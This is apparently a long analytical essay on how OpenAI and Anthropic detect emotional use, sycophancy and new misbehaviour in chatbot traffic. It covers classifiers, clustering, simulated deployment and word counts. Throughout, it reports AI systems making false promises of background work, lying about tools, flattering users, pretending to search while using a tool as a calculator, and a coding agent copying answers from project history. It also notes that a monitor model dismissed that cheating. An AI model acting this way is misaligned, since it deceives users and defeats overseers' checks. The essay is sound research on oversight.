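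### Twenty-five classifiers for emotional cues

By then, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had tried to measure emotional use of ChatGPT. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 classifiers, each a written question for a language model. The researchers chose what the classifiers would look for using published research and material such as the GPT-4o red-teaming data, so their choices depended partly on what testers had noticed.

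The classifiers work in two stages. Five broad ones check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and possible dependence on the model. Twenty narrow ones check for specific cues: twelve in the user's messages, such as expressions of affection, six in the model's replies, such as pet names, and two in exchanges between them. A narrow classifier runs only if at least one of the broad classifiers linked to it returns a yes; otherwise the software records a no for it. A conversation about a spreadsheet therefore usually needs five classifier runs instead of 25.

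Running narrow classifiers only on conversations that a broad classifier has flagged saves computing but misses some cases. If the broad stage catches 80% of the conversations that contain a cue, and the narrow stage catches 90% of those it receives, together they catch only 72%. For example, if ChatGPT calls someone "sweetie" while explaining a spreadsheet, and no broad classifier flags the conversation, the pet-name classifier never runs.

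The published counts seem to conflict. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes an analysis of "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions", while the paper gives roughly 36 million classifications of over 3 million conversations. The 40 million figure probably counts classifier runs. The paper's figures work out to about 12 runs per conversation, which is plausible because each conversation can need from five to 25. The paper also analyzes 398,707 conversations for a preliminary comparison of text and voice, and 31,857 from a controlled trial.

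The main analysis compared a random sample of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with ChatGPT, with heavy users of the feature. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users by voice messages on any day counted as a heavy user from then on.

Phang and colleagues then looked more closely at about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English. For most cues, most of these people triggered the classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. Cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

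A platform-wide average can easily hide such a small group. Suppose 990 out of 1,000 users show a cue in 1% of their conversations, and the rate for the other ten rises from 5% to 50%. If everyone has the same number of conversations, the average rises only from 1.04% to 1.49%.

The researchers also surveyed users, received 4,076 replies, and could compare the answers with classifier results for around 400 people. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the cues reflect how people feel about the product. But people chose whether to answer, and most of those surveyed did not consider ChatGPT a friend.

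### What the cues could not reveal

The classifiers would probably fail to flag a man who has ChatGPT choose his clothes, his lunch and his replies to his mother, because he may depend on it heavily without ever sounding lonely or affectionate. They also processed only English transcripts, which leave out tone of voice. To protect privacy, the software kept only the classifiers' answers, so the researchers couldn't go back to the conversations to look for a kind of emotional use they had left off the list.

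Counting cues also doesn't explain them. In the preliminary comparison, most cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. But the controlled trial, which randomly assigned 981 people to voice or text for 28 days, found no clear evidence that voice makes people more emotional. Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want emotional contact tend to choose voice. The counts alone could have misled an analyst about the effect of voice, and a cluster of emotional voice conversations would have been just as misleading.

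People who spent more time with ChatGPT during the trial were lonelier and socialized less at the end. But participants chose how long to use it beyond a required five minutes a day, so this result doesn't show that longer use caused the loneliness.

### Anthropic filtered first and clustered afterwards

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) applied Clio only to conversations that a classifier had already selected. The researchers began with 4,459,238 random conversations from April 6 to 18, 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku removed requests to write content, such as stories and blog posts, and sorted the rest into six preset categories: counseling, coaching, interpersonal advice, companionship, romantic roleplay and sexual roleplay. A conversation could belong to several categories, and roleplay counted only if the user had sent at least four messages.

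This left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the sample. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. These shares depend entirely on the classifier. According to the *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), human raters agreed with Claude on the conversation type 84.3% of the time.

Clio then grouped the topics within each category, and some of the results surprised the researchers. Coaching conversations ranged from job searches to the nature of consciousness. Counseling conversations included people working through anxiety and others who wanted help with clinical documents and assessment materials. The filter had instructions to exclude case summaries and other writing *about* counseling, so clustering may have exposed some of the filter's mistakes.

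The researchers also noticed that long coaching or counseling conversations occasionally turned into companionship, even though the user hadn't come for that. This is the study's best example of an unexpected pattern. A one-sentence summary of a conversation's topic could easily omit such a change.

Anthropic also used clustering to check the six categories. In a separate sample of 116,015 conversations, Claude judged whether each one mattered emotionally to the user. Of those that did, 86% fitted at least one category. The Clio clusters with the most disagreement between the two judgments often concerned medical information, dream interpretation or poetry analysis. Anthropic had deliberately excluded these topics because it regarded them as requests for information. But some of these users may also have wanted reassurance, as a person asking about a lump at five in the morning might.

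In the study, users' language became slightly more positive during supportive conversations. Anthropic called the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring, but its measure would count a suicidal user who grew calmer as an improvement. Anthropic told Claude to rate only emotional tone, and gave "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a positive message.

### Psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance

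Suicide was already a known category, and OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm. It later became public that this protection could fail. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) said that safety training may degrade in long conversations and that classifiers sometimes underestimated the severity of content they should have blocked.

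In an August post, OpenAI wrote that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to publish sooner than planned. That month, Adam Raine's parents sued the company over his death by suicide. PolitiFact reports that seven other parties filed suits in November, with claims including wrongful death and negligence. Families and courts did much to make the problem public, but they may not have been the first to tell OpenAI about it. The company had written about users in distress a few weeks before the August post.

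The same post gives an example that a classifier for sadness or despair would miss. After two nights without sleep, someone cheerfully tells ChatGPT that they are invincible and can drive 24 hours a day. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT might not recognize the danger and could reinforce the belief by asking curious questions.

The figures below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which gives estimates for three categories and describes the detailed written guides OpenAI used to define them.

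| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, so the two numbers in that row measure slightly different things. A person can appear in more than one row.

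A small percentage can still mean many people. ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users in early 2025, and 0.15% of 400 million is 600,000. Rates this low are also easy to get wrong, because even a few false alarms can inflate them. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

More than 170 clinicians helped with this work. OpenAI says it defined a problem, started to measure it, and then asked outside experts to review the definitions. It doesn't credit the clinicians with discovering the categories, but says those it consulted "validated" its choice to focus on psychosis and mania. Clinicians also rated the model's replies, and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable.

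Emotional reliance has the clearest history. Testers noticed signs of attachment by mid-2024, the classifiers measured related cues that autumn, and OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard release tests in October 2025. That was more than a year after testers noticed the first signs, so in this case the longest delay came after the behavior was found.

### Disempowerment and personal guidance on Claude

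Conversation logs played a larger role in Sharma and colleagues' study of disempowerment, meaning ways in which Claude might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. The researchers identified some of their warning signs through open-ended exploration of the data.

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025, and found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of them. They found signs that beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations (about 720), and that actions had been in 0.018% (about 270). They detected no case in which a user's value judgments had clearly been distorted, which could mean that such cases are very rare or that people seldom say during a chat that their values have changed.

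Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) returned to a use the company already knew about. In roughly 6% of conversations, a classifier found people asking what they should do in their own lives. It sorted these conversations into nine domains taken from earlier research. Health and wellness made up 27% of them, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

The nine domains covered 98% of the guidance conversations. The remaining 750 or so would be a sensible place to look for something new.

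A second classifier checked Claude's replies for sycophancy and found it in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In the relationship conversations, Anthropic found that Claude gave in more often when users pushed back. Anthropic used these patterns to create training examples for later models. It had a name for sycophancy long before this study, but sorting the results by domain showed where the problem was worst.

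### Five figures for similar uses

In late November 2026, several news outlets reported that people seek life advice in about 15% of ChatGPT conversations. This figure is not on any of OpenAI's pages. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, explains that it comes from an internal document that an employee gave to The New York Times. Almost half of the advice concerned relationships and other interpersonal problems.

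The table compares this figure with earlier ones.

| Source | What it counted | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published study, September 2025 | Relationships, feelings and personal reflection on ChatGPT | 1.9% |
| Anthropic, June 2025 | Six kinds of emotional conversation on Claude | 2.9% |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Requests for personal guidance on Claude | About 6% |
| Washington Post, November 2025 | ChatGPT conversations that seemed to be about emotions | About 10% |
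| Internal OpenAI document, reported November 2026 | Life advice on ChatGPT | About 15% |

The first figure comes from the study announced in OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. According to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*, OpenAI's researchers called this use "fairly small" and contrasted their finding with other research that found therapy to be a core use of chatbots. The Washington Post's figure appears in Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025).

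The table's figures of 1.9% and 15% cover different categories, so they can't be read as a rise. Life advice can include a question about a mortgage, which would not count as personal reflection. Even the interpersonal part of the ChatGPT figure, about 7% of all conversations, is hard to compare with the roughly 0.7% on Claude that concerned relationship guidance, because the two services have different users and Anthropic counted each conversation only under its main topic. To measure growth, OpenAI would have to apply one definition to conversations from both years.

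According to the leaked document, OpenAI's model behavior team had also reviewed ChatGPT's relationship advice and warned that ChatGPT could inflame emotions, start analyzing before it had enough context, and give definite answers to questions such as "Will he love me again?" OpenAI's staff therefore knew of these problems before the press reported them, but Faisal doesn't say what prompted the review. OpenAI told the Times that it was working with mental health experts on a test for difficult relationship questions.

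### What builds up over months

Suppose a woman asks Claude about her partner every night for four months. Clio summarizes each conversation's topic in one sentence, so each summary might read "The user asked for advice about a partner's message." Clio would probably put all 120 conversations in a cluster about relationship advice, along with those of people who asked once. The cluster's title would be accurate but wouldn't suggest dependence. A cue classifier might flag the nights when she sounded lonely, but the other conversations would contain no cues for it to detect.

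Titles are unreliable even for single conversations. Anthropic's 2025 study found a cluster called "navigate romantic relationship challenges" under companionship and a similar one under romantic roleplay. The researchers thought both might belong under interpersonal advice.

An analyst could have Claude answer a different question, such as whether the user seems to depend on Claude. This requires someone to have already thought of dependence, and it only works if signs of dependence appear in the conversation Claude reads.

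Random sampling makes the problem worse. If a company samples one conversation in 100, a person with 120 conversations will contribute about one. Anthropic's 2025 sample averaged at most 1.15 conversations per user in every category. Anthropic concluded that a few heavy users had not driven its results, which is useful for estimating shares, but with so few conversations per user, the sample could show almost nothing about any one person's history. The 2026 guidance study, which filtered for unique users, could show even less.

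Classifiers can follow people over time if a company links the results to accounts. Phang and colleagues did this for heavy users over about three months. For each day, they calculated the share of a person's conversations that showed a given cue, and fitted a straight line:

share = a + b × day

The slope, b, is the average daily change in the share. A slope of 0.005 means the share rises by half a percentage point a day, or 45 points in 90 days. Among people with at least 14 days of use, the share stayed flat or fell for most and clearly rose for a small group.

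This is the most direct evidence in these studies about gradual change, and nobody had to read the conversations to get it. The method needs a list of cues, though, and fitting a straight line can miss a crisis. If someone's share rises steadily from zero to 60% by the middle of the period and falls back to zero at the same rate, the slope is zero. The researchers also couldn't tell whether a rise came from ChatGPT's behavior or from something in the person's life, such as a divorce.

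OpenAI has since tried to connect conversations while people are using ChatGPT. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. In OpenAI's tests on its default model, the summaries improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only for these serious risks, so they would not reveal slowly growing dependence.

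A company could also have a model read summaries of everything one user has written, as Anthropic did to catch click farms. This would work better for the woman with the 120 conversations than clustering by topic or scoring each night separately. But the company would be compiling a report on the marriage of someone who has broken no rule, which is much harder to justify than a report on a spammer.

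### Records that would settle who noticed first

The table below gives the earliest sign of each concern in the published accounts above.

| Concern | Earliest sign | Where it came from | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | Early 2023 | OpenAI already trained for it | Estimates from traffic, October 2025 |
| Attachment to ChatGPT | By mid-2024 | Red teamers and internal testers | Classifiers, March 2025 |
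| Emotional support from Claude | Before June 2025 | Users' anecdotes | Classifier, then Clio, June 2025 |
| Psychosis and mania | By August 2025 | Not stated | Estimates from traffic, October 2025 |
| Warning signs of disempowerment | No date given | Researchers' first look at Claude traffic | Fixed criteria, January 2026 |
| Overconfident relationship advice from ChatGPT | By November 2026 | OpenAI staff review | None published |

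In the table, only disempowerment is clearly attributed to an open-ended look at traffic. This doesn't prove that clustering failed in the other cases, because internal findings become public much less easily than lawsuits and leaked documents. For example, an analyst at OpenAI or Anthropic may have noticed a cluster of lonely users in 2024 and only mentioned it in a meeting.

To settle the matter, companies would need to publish a dated record for each category, showing when someone first noticed it, who or what drew attention to it (a cluster, a classifier, a clinician, a user or a journalist), and when the company first measured it and added a test. A company that still had conversations from before the category was noticed could also give a sample to analysts who didn't know what to look for. If they identified the emotional use from the clusters, clustering could have found it earlier,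 whether or not anyone had tried.

Researchers outside the companies could run a similar test on newer behavior. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 people in the United States agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The project has analyzed 3.4 million of these conversations. The panel began too late to show who first noticed emotional use, but it follows the same people for a year. Researchers could cluster conversations from the early months, record which uses looked new or worrying, and then check which of those uses grew and which important changes they had missed.

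## Faults in the model's own conduct

A summary of the user's request can record that the user wanted comfort, but it leaves out what the model did wrong in its reply. The same fault can also appear in conversations about many subjects. A chatbot that praises a plumber's fair prices without knowing what the plumber charges might also invent a hobby for a wedding toast, an award for a job application and a good deed for an obituary. Clio would normally put these conversations in four separate clusters because the users asked for different things.

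If a model invents a detail in 1% of 200,000 conversations, 2,000 conversations contain an invented detail. If a system sorted all the conversations by subject into 2,000 clusters of about 100 each, there would be roughly one such conversation per cluster, and no cluster's title would mention the invented detail. If the system instead described what the model did wrong in each reply and grouped those descriptions, the same 2,000 cases could form one large cluster.

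*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) measured a similar effect with AI agents that write software. Grouping the raw text of an agent's actions can sort them by software project instead of by what the agent was doing. To avoid this, the paper's tool has a language model rewrite each action without project details in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why.

In one test, a coding model cheated by looking up the correct answers in a project's stored history, which the test exposed by mistake. These look-ups made up 79 of its 4,006 actions. A reviewer who followed the tool's suggested reading order would have reached the first look-up after about 3 actions, compared with about 31 without the rewriting step and 29 when reading at random. The rewriting step helped less in two other tests.

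A search for faults therefore has to group replies by what the model did. Most replies are fine, so it also needs a way to pick out the ones worth describing.

### Starting from a worsening mood

In Sheahan's method at OpenAI, AI judges examine conversations in which the user's mood got worse and diagnose any fault in ChatGPT's replies. Software then clusters the diagnoses, so each cluster represents a type of fault, whatever the users were asking about.

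In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro (a small program that automates spreadsheet work) to delete certain data. The request didn't make clear whether to clear only the cells in particular columns or remove whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and reported, with surprise and annoyance, that it had deleted all their data.

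Clustering by subject would put this conversation with other requests for Excel help, most of which probably went well. The code might also look fine to a reviewer, since it fit one reading of the request. Sheahan notes that the fault would have been hard to detect without the user's next message. She counts it as a minor breach of the Model Spec, which tells the model to ask clarifying questions when appropriate.

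In another case, ChatGPT promised to keep working on a task in the background and gave delivery times, although it could not work between messages. The user waited for several hours, asked it to go faster, and then asked where the work was. ChatGPT contradicted its earlier progress reports and admitted that it could not do what it had promised. The judge inferred that the promises were false by comparing ChatGPT's statements, but a reviewer who saw only the first promise might have believed it.

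The same false promise could appear in conversations about a slide deck, a translation or a novel, and grouping the diagnoses would bring those conversations together. The judges also noticed smaller habits. In one conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same offer of further help instead of taking the obvious next step, until the user told it to stop.

To check the method, Sheahan compared the diagnoses for three models. Without being told what to expect, the judges found a stiff tone more often among GPT-5's faults than among GPT-4o's, which matched complaints on social media. This shows that the judges respond to real differences between models, but people already knew about those differences.

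The other main evidence is that conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to break the Model Spec. That makes them a better place to look than a random sample, but they may still contain only a small part of the breaches. If a share w of all conversations has a worsening mood, and breaches are twice as common there as elsewhere, then:

share of breaches in those conversations = 2w ÷ (1 + w)

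If mood worsens in 5% of conversations, the search covers about 9.5% of the breaches. Even if mood worsens in 20%, the search covers only a third of the breaches. The judges never examine the conversations that contain the rest.

### Users who leave satisfied

One of Sheahan's examples shows how much the search depends on the user's apparent mood. A user asked ChatGPT to polish a message begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges examined the conversation only because they took the distress mentioned in the messages as the user's own. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch". A scammer who wrote more cheerful messages might have escaped notice.

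A search based on users' mood would probably miss many cases in which Claude misleads people. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs because of what Claude said got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline, and most of these users went on believing. Conversations in which people had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude wrote and then regretting it, got a thumbs-up far less often. A mood-based search would probably find many of these, but the false beliefs may do more harm because nobody corrects them. People chose which conversations to rate, though, and a thumbs-up is only a rough guide to mood.

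*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science*. Across 11 models, chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In controlled experiments with 2,405 participants, those who received validating advice became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, yet they trusted and preferred the chatbots that gave it.

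How often users notice a fault also depends on the subject. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where people can run the code and see it break. Creative writing was associated with what they call the silent mismatch, in which the model's response serves a different goal from the user's but is plausible enough that the user doesn't object. Sheahan's method is therefore better suited to finding faults like deleted spreadsheet rows than faults like the wrong emphasis in a eulogy.

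OpenAI had already run into the problem of satisfied users with its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company then tested the model on a small number of users and looked at how they rated it, which of two replies they preferred, and how they used it. It therefore approved the model using measures that favored agreeable replies in much the same way as the training had.

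The other release tests covered subjects such as math, coding and general usefulness, but not sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for invented facts and deception more to track progress than to block releases. It also had researchers studying emotional reliance and *mirroring*, in which a model reflects a user's views or feelings back, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

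The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so it was a known kind of fault. A predefined grader, a model with written instructions for spotting sycophancy, could have compared the old and new versions on the same conversations. Expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but this open-ended evidence was too vague to outweigh favorable numbers. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and says it will block a release over behavior problems even if the users who try the model like it.

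### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A company can also look for faults before any user has reacted. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this by combining an open search with fixed categories:

1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
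2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. The researchers add any important new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for a grader for each category, and count the cases. The counts serve as forecasts.
5. After the release, the same graders count cases in real traffic, and the researchers compare the two.

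When the audit finds a possible new behavior, a separate review uses a written rubric to determine whether it is new or belongs in an existing category. If it is new, the researchers define a grader for it and count how often it occurs in the sample. The audit is open-ended, while the graders are predefined classifiers that label only the model's final reply. For categories of misaligned conduct, the graders also read the model's private reasoning.

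The study used 20 categories and about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Eleven categories cover disallowed or sensitive content, such as harassment and emotional reliance. The other nine mostly cover dishonest or evasive conduct, including false promises of background work. The table compares some of the forecast rates for GPT-5.4 with the actual rates, in cases per 100,000 replies. The team fixed these forecasts after the release but before looking at the actual rates.

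| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did very well at forecasting lying about tools, which more than tripled. It wrongly forecast that made-up facts would become less common. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across several releases was off by a factor of 1.5.

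Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which cover nine of the content categories and reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate in one of those categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the usual tests did so in 7 (54%). With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual tests in 16.

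A forecast that reused the previous model's rates was harder to beat. The team had predicted in advance that the simulation would do better than this, but the results for GPT-5.4 did not support the prediction. The simulation was closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a company can't know beforehand which categories those will be.

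### Calculator hacking and the search for new misbehavior

*Calculator hacking* first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. A user who got the right answer would have had little reason to complain, and the behavior could occur in a conversation on any subject that involved arithmetic.

Williams and colleagues report that their audit of a simulated release would have exposed this behavior before GPT-5.1 came out, but they ran the audit afterwards, when they already knew about the behavior. They describe the result as limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity because it rests on one fairly common behavior. This was the only significant new form of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic from these releases.

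Calculator hacking was hard to forecast even though it had a name and a grader. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, a large drop from GPT-5.2, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The team attributes most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product, and particularly suspects the software it used to generate the replies, which it has since changed. It estimates that with a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

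This also affects the open audit, which uses the same simulated replies. Among 200,000 replies, there would be about 70 cases of calculator hacking at the real rate but only three or four at the simulated rate, which an audit could easily miss. If a simulated tool behaves differently from the real one, a new fault that depends on that tool might go undetected until release.

The team also registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in GPT-5.4's real ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more, which is roughly one reply in 35,000. They chose the threshold by asking how common a behavior would have to be to appear at least 10 times in a sample of 700,000. At that rate it would appear 20 times on average, and:

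probability of fewer than 10 cases ≈ 0.5%

If there are up to 10 new kinds of misbehavior, the chance that at least one of them reaches the threshold but appears fewer than 10 times is at most 10 × 0.5% = 5%.

The audit of real conversations found no new kind of behavior, as the team had predicted. But the calculation assumes that the audit detects every new behavior that appears at least 10 times. If it detected only half of them, the chance of missing a behavior at the threshold would be about 50%, however large the sample.

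There is some reason to doubt that assumption. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent looking up the answer in a project's history, the model's output described this as "a routine investigation step". The model identified the cheating only after they gave it a report describing the problem. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may also be persuaded by that reasoning.

Even a perfect audit would miss very rare faults. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

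### What could have found the goblins

ChatGPT also began using goblin metaphors more often during the same releases. The audit covered only misaligned conduct, so a harmless metaphor was outside its scope. Even an open-ended search for misbehavior can miss changes that a search for any new behavior might catch.

In November 2025, the word count that followed users' complaints and one researcher's hunch showed "goblin" up 175% and "gremlin" up 52%, which did not seem especially alarming. After GPT-5.4 came out, both users and staff noticed a bigger increase. OpenAI then broke the mentions down by the personality that users had chosen for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" setting accounted for 2.5% of replies and 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy reply therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as a reply with any other setting:

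(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

This led the researchers to the cause, a training reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward had given higher scores to replies with "goblin" or "gremlin", and the habit had spread to replies without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but it had already begun training GPT-5.5. Employees soon noticed goblins in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A search of GPT-5.5's training data also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which the researcher had not originally suspected.

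Clustering by subject could not have found this, because the creatures appeared in metaphors about all sorts of subjects. A fixed grader would have found it only if someone had thought to check for goblins. Sheahan's judges might have identified the overfamiliar tone, since users complained about it, but they might not have mentioned the creatures.

The simplest analysis that could have found the goblins without anyone looking for them is to count every word in the old and new models' replies and list the words whose use rose most. Researchers already use a similar method on scientific writing. According to Wu and colleagues, Kobak and colleagues tracked excess vocabulary in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts.

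The count would need a large sample. OpenAI does not give the number of replies that mentioned goblins, but suppose the rate rose by 175%, from 4 to 11 per 100,000. In a million replies from each model, mentions would rise from 40 to 110. Chance alone would typically change the difference by about 12 (the square root of 150), so an increase of 70 would stand out even among tens of thousands of other words. In a thousand replies from each, neither model would be likely to mention a goblin.

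Counts from real traffic also pick up changes in what people talk about. A popular new film about goblins, for example, would push "goblin" up the list. Having both models reply to the same past conversations, as in deployment simulation, removes this problem because the users' messages are identical. Comparing all the words used under each personality setting could also have found the goblins, and would have pointed to the Nerdy setting straight away.

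*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two more elaborate ways of comparing models without starting from a list of faults. Both models answered the same 1,000 WildChat prompts. In the first method, a language model describes how each pair of replies differs, and software clusters the descriptions. The second method uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that appear more often in one model's replies than in the other's.

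Both methods detected an undocumented increase in tables between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers confirmed by counting that the share of replies with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The first method described the change as presenting "organized and structured information", while the second identified the characters that draw the table's lines. The second method therefore seems better suited to finding goblins. The first might have described them as something like "uses playful language", which is accurate but doesn't mention goblins.

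Both methods failed on a model trained to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. Its replies to the WildChat prompts never expressed the assumption in words, so neither method had anything to detect.

Zhong and colleagues provide the best example here of an open comparison finding a fault that was new to the people running the test. They compared several models on Commit0, a test in which models rewrite code that the organizers have removed. One group of actions, unusually common for MiniMax-M2.5, involved browsing the project's history and copying the original code. When the organizers closed this loophole, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. The loophole was new, although people had already reported the same type of cheating in another coding test.

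Comparing models can miss faults too. If every model in the test had copied the code equally often, the comparison would not have revealed it, and Zhong and colleagues warn that a fault seen in very few sessions may not form a visible group. A person also has to sort through the many differences that are not faults, such as more frequent use of tables.

### A blind trial on one release

We can't tell from these cases whether open audits or fixed graders find more faults, because each began with different information. Williams and colleagues knew about calculator hacking before they audited GPT-5.1, and a researcher had noticed the goblins before anyone counted them. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same replies from the same release, before anyone knew what was wrong with the model.

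One team would run only graders that the company had finalized before the new model existed. The other would run an open audit without seeing the list of graders. Neither team would see user complaints, testers' remarks or the other team's results, and both would get the same computing budget and hours of human review. Each team would submit a dated, sealed list of faults before the release. After perhaps six months, the company would compare both lists with all the faults found by then, however they were found.

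That comparison would still miss faults that nobody discovers. A third team could train hidden faults into a test copy of the model at known rates, such as one reply in 1,000 and one in 50,000. Some should fit the graders' categories and others should not, and at least one should be as harmless as mentioning a goblin. The share of planted faults that each team found would give a direct estimate of recall, which had to be assumed in the preregistered test on GPT-5.4.

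The open audit would also need a check against false discoveries, like the split samples that Egami and colleagues recommend. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes such a check for comparing two models. A language model looks at about 20 pairs of replies to one set of prompts and proposes a difference between the models. A blind test on a second set then checks whether that difference distinguishes them.

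If the open audit found planted faults that the graders could not cover, without producing too many false leads, a company would have good reason to run one before every release. If it found only what the graders found, the money would be better spent on more graders. The trial should also record whether each finding was specific enough to act on, because the testers' vague warning about GPT-4o was right but didn't stop the release.

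Outside researchers could run a smaller version on public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three newer models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. They were right about which of two models would behave better in a given category about 64% of the time.

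## Rare and severe cases

A fault that appears in one in 1,000 replies leaves plenty of examples to group or count. But a single conversation could help someone make a biological weapon, and a single agent session can damage a company's systems. Such cases are rare, so both clustering and predefined classifiers have trouble finding them, though for different reasons.

### Ten conversations in a million

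Suppose a company sorts 1,000,000 conversations into 10,000 clusters, averaging 100 conversations each. A pattern that occurs in 2,000 conversations can fill about 20 clusters, but one that occurs in only ten will probably be hidden in a cluster about something else. The company also has a classifier for the rarer pattern, which catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of other conversations.

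| Conversations with the pattern | Clusters it could fill | Cases the classifier catches | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | About 20 | 1,800 | About 1,000 | 64% |
| 100 | About 1 | 90 | About 1,000 | 8% |
| 10 | Probably none | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 | None | 0.9 on average | About 1,000 | 0.09% |

The number of false alarms stays the same because almost all conversations are harmless in every row. The classifier still catches nine of the ten rare cases if someone has defined the category.

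K-means tends to absorb small groups because of J, the total squared distance that it tries to minimize. Merging a group of m summaries with a group of n summaries, when their centers are a distance d apart, raises J by:

m × n ÷ (m + n) × d²

Merging ten unusual summaries with 90 ordinary ones therefore adds 9d² to the total. Since the number of clusters is fixed, keeping the ten separate means giving up a cluster elsewhere, perhaps by merging two ordinary groups of 50 whose centers are a distance b apart, which would add 25b². Keeping the ten separate gives the lower total only if d is more than about 1.7 times b. For a single unusual conversation, d would have to be about five times b.

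A case absorbed into a larger cluster is also unlikely to affect the cluster's title. Clio's naming model receives only 50 random summaries from inside each cluster, so any particular summary in a cluster of 100 has an even chance of being included. Even if it is included, the title has to suit the other 99 conversations. Clio is therefore a poor way to find a single case of extreme misuse, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. In research runs, the aggregation threshold would hide such a case even if it had its own cluster.

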